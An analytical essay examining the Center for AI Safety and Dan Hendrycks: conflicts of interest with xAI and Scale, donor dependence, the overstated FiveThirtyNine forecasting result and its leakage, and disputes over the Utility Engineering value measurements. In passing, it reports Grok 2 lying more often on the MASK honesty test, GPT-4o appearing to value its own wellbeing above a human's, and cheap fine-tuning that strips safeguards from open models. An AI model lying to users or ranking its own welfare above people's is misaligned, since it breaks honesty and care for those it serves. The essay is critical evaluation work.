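Under these terms, there is almost no money to worry about. Hendrycks's advice was mostly about risk. Observer's *Meet the Researcher Elon Musk Pays $1 a Year to Safeguard A.I* (2025) describes work on keeping models within danger limits for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tightening those limits over time. Hendrycks also measured political bias, including "covert activism", in which a chatbot consistently presents one side's facts more favorably. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic remarks in 2025, he said,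 the company added checks and delays before releasing updates.

An unpaid adviser can still be partial, because he may want to keep his access or like the people he works with. The company also gains from having a well-known safety researcher associated with it. Hendrycks told an audience in October 2025 that Musk took AI safety "much more seriously" than other executives, citing Musk's support for SB 1047. The comparison was fair with regard to the bill, which no other large developer had formally endorsed, but more doubtful as a judgement of xAI's own conduct.

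That conduct had drawn criticism a few months earlier, when xAI released a new model without the usual document on its safety tests. According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, a researcher named Marks complained that Google and OpenAI at least did some safety assessment before release and recorded the findings, while xAI did not. Hendrycks replied that it was "false" to say xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, but outsiders could not check the tests without a published account of them. He was asking people to accept an adviser's word, although his own work to build the field depends on published, repeatable tests.

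Hendrycks's roles also gave opponents a way to cast doubt on his lobbying. *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (Quach, 2024) introduced him as both a chief backer of the California bill and the safety adviser at Musk's start-up, xAI. In 2026, CAIS led a public attack on Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. Exame noted that the signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. A reader who knew only that Hendrycks had advised a rival could reasonably have wondered about his motives, though he had no equity in xAI that could gain from Anthropic's troubles and had worried about AI companies long before he worked for Musk.

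The tie to Scale AI affects research more directly, because Scale co-wrote several of CAIS's benchmarks and sells to some of the developers whose models those benchmarks rank. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its work on superintelligence. Meta now owns nearly half of a company that helps write tests that can rank Meta's own models. That is a reason for outsiders to audit the benchmarks, though it isn't evidence that anyone biased them.

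### Dependence on a few donors

FTX and Open Philanthropy provided most of CAIS's traceable early funding. More recent funders include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks. Pirate Wires presented the Open Philanthropy grants as a sign that CAIS was part of the effective altruism movement. Judging by his 2026 essay attacking utilitarians in the movement, Hendrycks was probably no longer following its funders' wishes, but Open Philanthropy had stopped funding CAIS by then.

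CAIS makes a similar argument about others in *AISN #86*, where it blames Anthropic-linked funding for researchers' silence about the company. If that is true, CAIS cannot easily claim that its own choice of targets was unaffected in 2023, when its largest known donor was the foundation of an Anthropic investor. Research is less exposed to this pressure than campaigning, because a donor who wants to change a benchmark score has to get the questions or the scoring changed, and other people might notice.

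### The forecasting bot that beat the crowd

The clearest case of an exaggerated finding dates from 8 September 2024, when Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng et al., 2024), which Hendrycks wrote with four colleagues, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine that could estimate the probability of almost any future event. The political forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away, and the paper presented the bot as evidence that it had arrived.

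FiveThirtyNine was a set of instructions for GPT-4o. Given a question about whether an event would happen, the model searched for news articles, summarised the main facts, and listed and weighed reasons the event might or might not happen. It then adjusted for the tendency of news to be negative and sensational, estimated a probability, checked it and gave a final one.

The researchers tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus, a site that combines people's predictions about events into a crowd forecast. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers tried to limit the bot to older information. They relied on GPT-4o's training data ending in October 2023 and restricted the bot's searches to articles published before a certain date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

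They called the bot superhuman because crowds usually forecast better than individuals, so a bot that matches a crowd beats most people. The word is defensible on that definition, but many readers would take it to mean better than any human method. The bot's lead over the crowd was also tiny, at 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy usually means the share of events for which a forecast fell on the right side of 50%. If it means that here, the lead amounts to about one of the 177 events.

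Accuracy of that kind is a poor measure of forecasting anyway, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% alike. The Brier score, for which lower is better, distinguishes between them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a research review, gives Brier scores of 0.0999 for the bot and 0.0952 for the crowd. The bot beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, a correction that makes all of a forecaster's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule.

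For instance, a forecaster might be underconfident, so that events it rates at 80% happen 89% of the time. A simple version of the correction raises the odds to a power, such as 1.5, which turns 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (89%). The average Brier score on those events improves from 0.107 to 0.099, though the forecaster has learned nothing new about them. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asked whether the bot would still have won if the researchers had corrected the crowd's forecasts too.

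### How the future leaked into the test

The more serious problem was that the bot could see information from after the events it was forecasting. A copy of the announcement posted on LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, began to draw objections the same day. One reader searched for news about an Israeli attack on Iran, an example that Phan and colleagues had used, and limited the dates to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its text included updates from April 2024, within the period the bot was supposed to forecast. The bot's code checked the publication date in a page's metadata, which also gave the year as 2022.

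Even unaltered old articles can reveal the answer. If an event happens, people go back to the articles that predicted it, and search engines may rank these higher than articles that predicted the opposite. A bot that reads the top results then gets a one-sided selection.

Danny Halawi, who had earlier written a paper on AI forecasting with Jacob Steinhardt, ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the bot's score was about halfway between that and the crowd's. Halawi also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of one of the original questions. He published these results informally, and at least one reader wanted somebody else to check them.

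The answers were sometimes logically inconsistent. A reader asked for the chance that Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got 35%, 30% and 30%. Anything that happens before 2030 has also happened before 2040, so the probability can't fall.

Hendrycks stood by the claim, and a co-author said he had screened out leaked articles more carefully than critics assumed. The original announcement already included the caveats that the bot did poorly on very recent events, could give inconsistent probabilities and was "decidedly subhuman in delimited ways". The copy on LessWrong calls it just an AI forecasting bot, while CAIS's page still describes it as superhuman. Staff at Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if Hendrycks entered the bot in a live tournament, where nobody yet knows the answers.

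Bots in general looked weaker in such tournaments. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared 44 bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals did better than the best bot on the 122 questions they answered, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.079). Paleka, Goel and colleagues later argued in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that leakage makes tests on past events hard to trust, and that good results on them may not carry over to real forecasting.

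Silver may still prove too pessimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that the best AI systems have since matched top human forecasters, and points to people who report large profits on prediction markets. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replies that nobody has properly measured this, because the only public ranking compares current AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts on different questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts. CAIS's test did not justify its claim in 2024, whoever is right about newer models.

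It is unclear whether advocacy caused the mistake. The result suited an organisation that wants people to believe AI is advancing quickly, and the announcement suggested that a bot like this could add the odds of SB 1047 becoming law to news stories about the bill. But FutureSearch found similar overstatement in three other papers from 2024, none of them by CAIS, and researchers gain attention from surprising results whether or not they also lobby. FutureSearch disclosed that it had an interest too, because it sells AI forecasting and a simple bot that worked this well would have made much of its work obsolete.

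### "Utility Engineering" and the price of a life

A second disputed finding comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which argued that large language models have developed consistent preferences of their own, some of them disturbing. CAIS led the work, and Hendrycks and Zhang were co-authors.

The researchers showed a model two states of the world and made it choose one. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model appears to want it. They assumed that the utility varies somewhat from one question to the next, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

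*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

Here Φ(*t*) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. If *x* has a mean utility of 1.0, *y* has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79%. A model's preferences are coherent when a single set of utilities predicts nearly all of its choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences than smaller ones.

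The headlines came from the researchers' "exchange rates". The researchers compared different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved. Suppose saving one person from country A has a utility of 2.3, and saving *N* people from country B has a utility of ln *N*. The model is then indifferent between the two when *N* is about 10, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

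Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that small changes in how researchers present survey-style questions can considerably alter measurements of a model's values. In a case study, they repeated the comparison of lives but let the model treat both options as equal, and much of the apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared. When a model has to choose, even a very slight lean is recorded as a preference, and the fitted curve can then convert that preference into a large ratio.

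Mazeika and colleagues have a reasonable defence of forced choices. Developers train models to say that all lives are equal, so a model may choose the neutral option because of this training, and forcing a choice may reveal a preference that would still affect its decisions. To settle this, researchers would have to watch models allocate something real, such as places in a queue, with the request worded in many ways. The finding that larger models choose more consistently is better supported than the exchange rates, but the exchange rates were easier to remember, and CAIS publicised both.

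### Results that did not suit the campaigns

Several of CAIS's published results make AI look weak, its rivals look good or its own tests look bad, which suggests that advocacy does not regularly bend its research. The safetywashing study classed two of Hendrycks's own benchmarks as largely measures of general capabilities. In the first Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent could do only 2.5% of freelance projects, which is awkward for anyone who warns that AI will soon replace human workers. On the honesty test MASK, Grok 2 lied in more of the examples than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Hendrycks was advising Grok's developer at the time. In 2026, CAIS put Anthropic's Fable 5 far ahead on the Remote Labor Index, months before it accused the company of recklessness.

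That last result is ambiguous, since a high score also supports the warning that Anthropic is moving fast. The list also includes only published results, and nobody outside CAIS knows what it chose not to publish. Still, the list shows that CAIS will release findings that embarrass Hendrycks or a company he advises. CAIS's weakest claims came from a four-page technical report on forecasting and from the most quotable part of a longer paper, and both made AI look more formidable than the evidence justified.

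### Do people discount the tests?

So far, the center's advocacy has mostly not deterred companies from using its research. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, but in February 2025 it advertised its new research agent with a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI could have left the exam out if it distrusted the test because of its authors' politics. However, it did well and so had good reason to report the score. A company with a poor result may be more likely to object to who wrote the questions.

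The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also used CAIS's HarmBench to test a Claude model in 2024. Legislative staff in Sacramento relied on the signatures CAIS had collected. Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the bill's thresholds and Hendrycks's investments, and their main objections did not depend on CAIS's benchmarks being wrong. It is too early to tell whether the 2026 statement will change how Anthropic or its supporters treat CAIS's tests.

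Other safety researchers have been less forgiving. During the forecasting dispute, one commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming* expected "reputational costs" for Hendrycks and for AI safety, because people might conclude that its advocates were careless with the truth. Another called leakage "a surprising mistake for a benchmarking expert to make". A third thought researchers deserve more than a day to answer criticism, and that the quick, sceptical response showed a healthy community. The damage came from an overstated result, and advocacy made the error matter more because people who share a cause with CAIS expected it to hurt them too.

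Some opponents distrust the organisation as a whole. A reader who accepts the charge in The Dossier that CAIS wants power for itself is unlikely to trust its measurements. CAIS's website makes its research and advocacy easy to connect by presenting benchmarks and campaigns side by side as ways to reduce the same risk. The 2026 statement also relied on the standing of a research organisation to support charges that were not based on any test of Anthropic's models.

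Hendrycks has claimed that some safety groups privately backed the 2026 statement but were afraid to sign it. This fits CAIS's complaint about Anthropic's influence over the field, but the claim is hard to check because those groups would probably also be afraid to confirm it. Groups may have had other reasons for not signing. For example, an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models needs the company's cooperation and might consider a public attack incompatible with that work.

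### Experiments on scientists who advocate

Experiments on other subjects suggest that a scientist's credibility depends more on what they advocate than on whether they advocate at all. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by a fictional climate scientist. Each participant saw one of six versions, ranging from reporting a finding to urging a specific policy. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in five of them, including one in which he called for limits on carbon emissions from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

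Taking sides between political parties is riskier. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans and told some of them that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less, and their requests for its articles on vaccines fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust in the journal barely rose.

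In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) had about 4,000 Americans rate invented profiles of academics. Respondents found politically neutral academics the most credible. The stronger an academic's political message, the more credibility they lost, and the loss was largest among respondents with opposing politics.

CAIS's campaigns have moved towards the riskier end of this range. The 2023 statement warned of a danger without proposing a policy, SB 1047 was a specific policy, and the 2026 statement accused a single company. But CAIS has avoided endorsing parties, and people on the left and right have signed its statements. Hendrycks's association with Musk may pose a larger partisan risk than anything CAIS has published, because Musk campaigned for Trump in 2024 and then worked in his administration.

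The experiments can't settle the question for CAIS. They measured how ordinary Americans reacted to a single message, usually about someone they didn't know. Machine learning researchers can read a paper and run its code, so they depend less on an author's reputation. Legislators are more like the people in the experiments, since few have time to check a benchmark, but they also have parties and donors to consider.

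### The case for doing both

People who run experiments on AI models can tell legislators things they need to know. Researchers using CAIS's cluster showed that a few hundred dollars of training could remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and a law that treated those safeguards as permanent would have failed. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* credits the bill's three co-sponsors with many of its specifics. Wiener needed groups that could explain what a safety test involves when he sought help turning a statement of goals into legal duties.

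But researchers could provide that knowledge without campaigning, by testifying to a committee or answering its staff's questions. The argument for campaigning is that industry does more than testify. AI companies and investors lobbied against SB 1047 with their own technical experts, so researchers who only answer questions leave the drafting and persuading to people paid by one side. Pirate Wires quotes the Action Fund's senior policy counsel as saying that CAIS set up the fund partly because Wiener had contacted them and they wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work".

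Separating the Center from the Action Fund satisfies tax law but protects the research less than it could. Hendrycks leads both organisations, so a critic of one can easily blame the other. If the Action Fund had a different president, the two would still share a cause, but Hendrycks could truthfully say he had no part in the lobbying.

The other defence of combining research with advocacy is that anyone can check a published test, even if its author has strong views. Critics counted the errors in MMLU, FutureHouse disputed the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and Halawi needed only CAIS's own code to repeat the forecasting test.

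However, an outsider who reruns a test can catch a wrong number but can't correct for tests that nobody built or results that nobody published. The correction to the forecasting claim also reached fewer people than the claim itself. FutureSearch counted more than half a million views of the announcement within two days, and The Decoder's *AI system FiveThirtyNine reportedly outperforms human forecasters* relayed it to the technology press. CAIS also withholds most of the Remote Labor Index to prevent cheating, so the public has to trust the organisation more on its most politically useful benchmark than it did on MMLU.

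### Organisations that mostly measure

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, publishes measurements and, unlike CAIS, mostly leaves campaigns to others. Joe Benton joined it in September 2026 after leaving Anthropic's safety team. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that he wanted to evaluate AI risks independently and keep the public informed. In the same announcement, he called for companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near-misses, and meet minimum standards that outsiders could verify. Some of these policy demands resemble the duties in SB 1047. METR's restraint therefore applies to what it does in its own name, and its staff can still express strong opinions.

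METR's restraint about advocacy helps it get access, because a developer is more willing to show an unreleased model to evaluators who are not campaigning against it. But evaluators who depend on access have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. CAIS sees the same weakness in groups that depend on Anthropic's money.

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and rarely campaigns, ran into trouble over its ties to OpenAI rather than over advocacy. OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and it withheld a set of problems from OpenAI.
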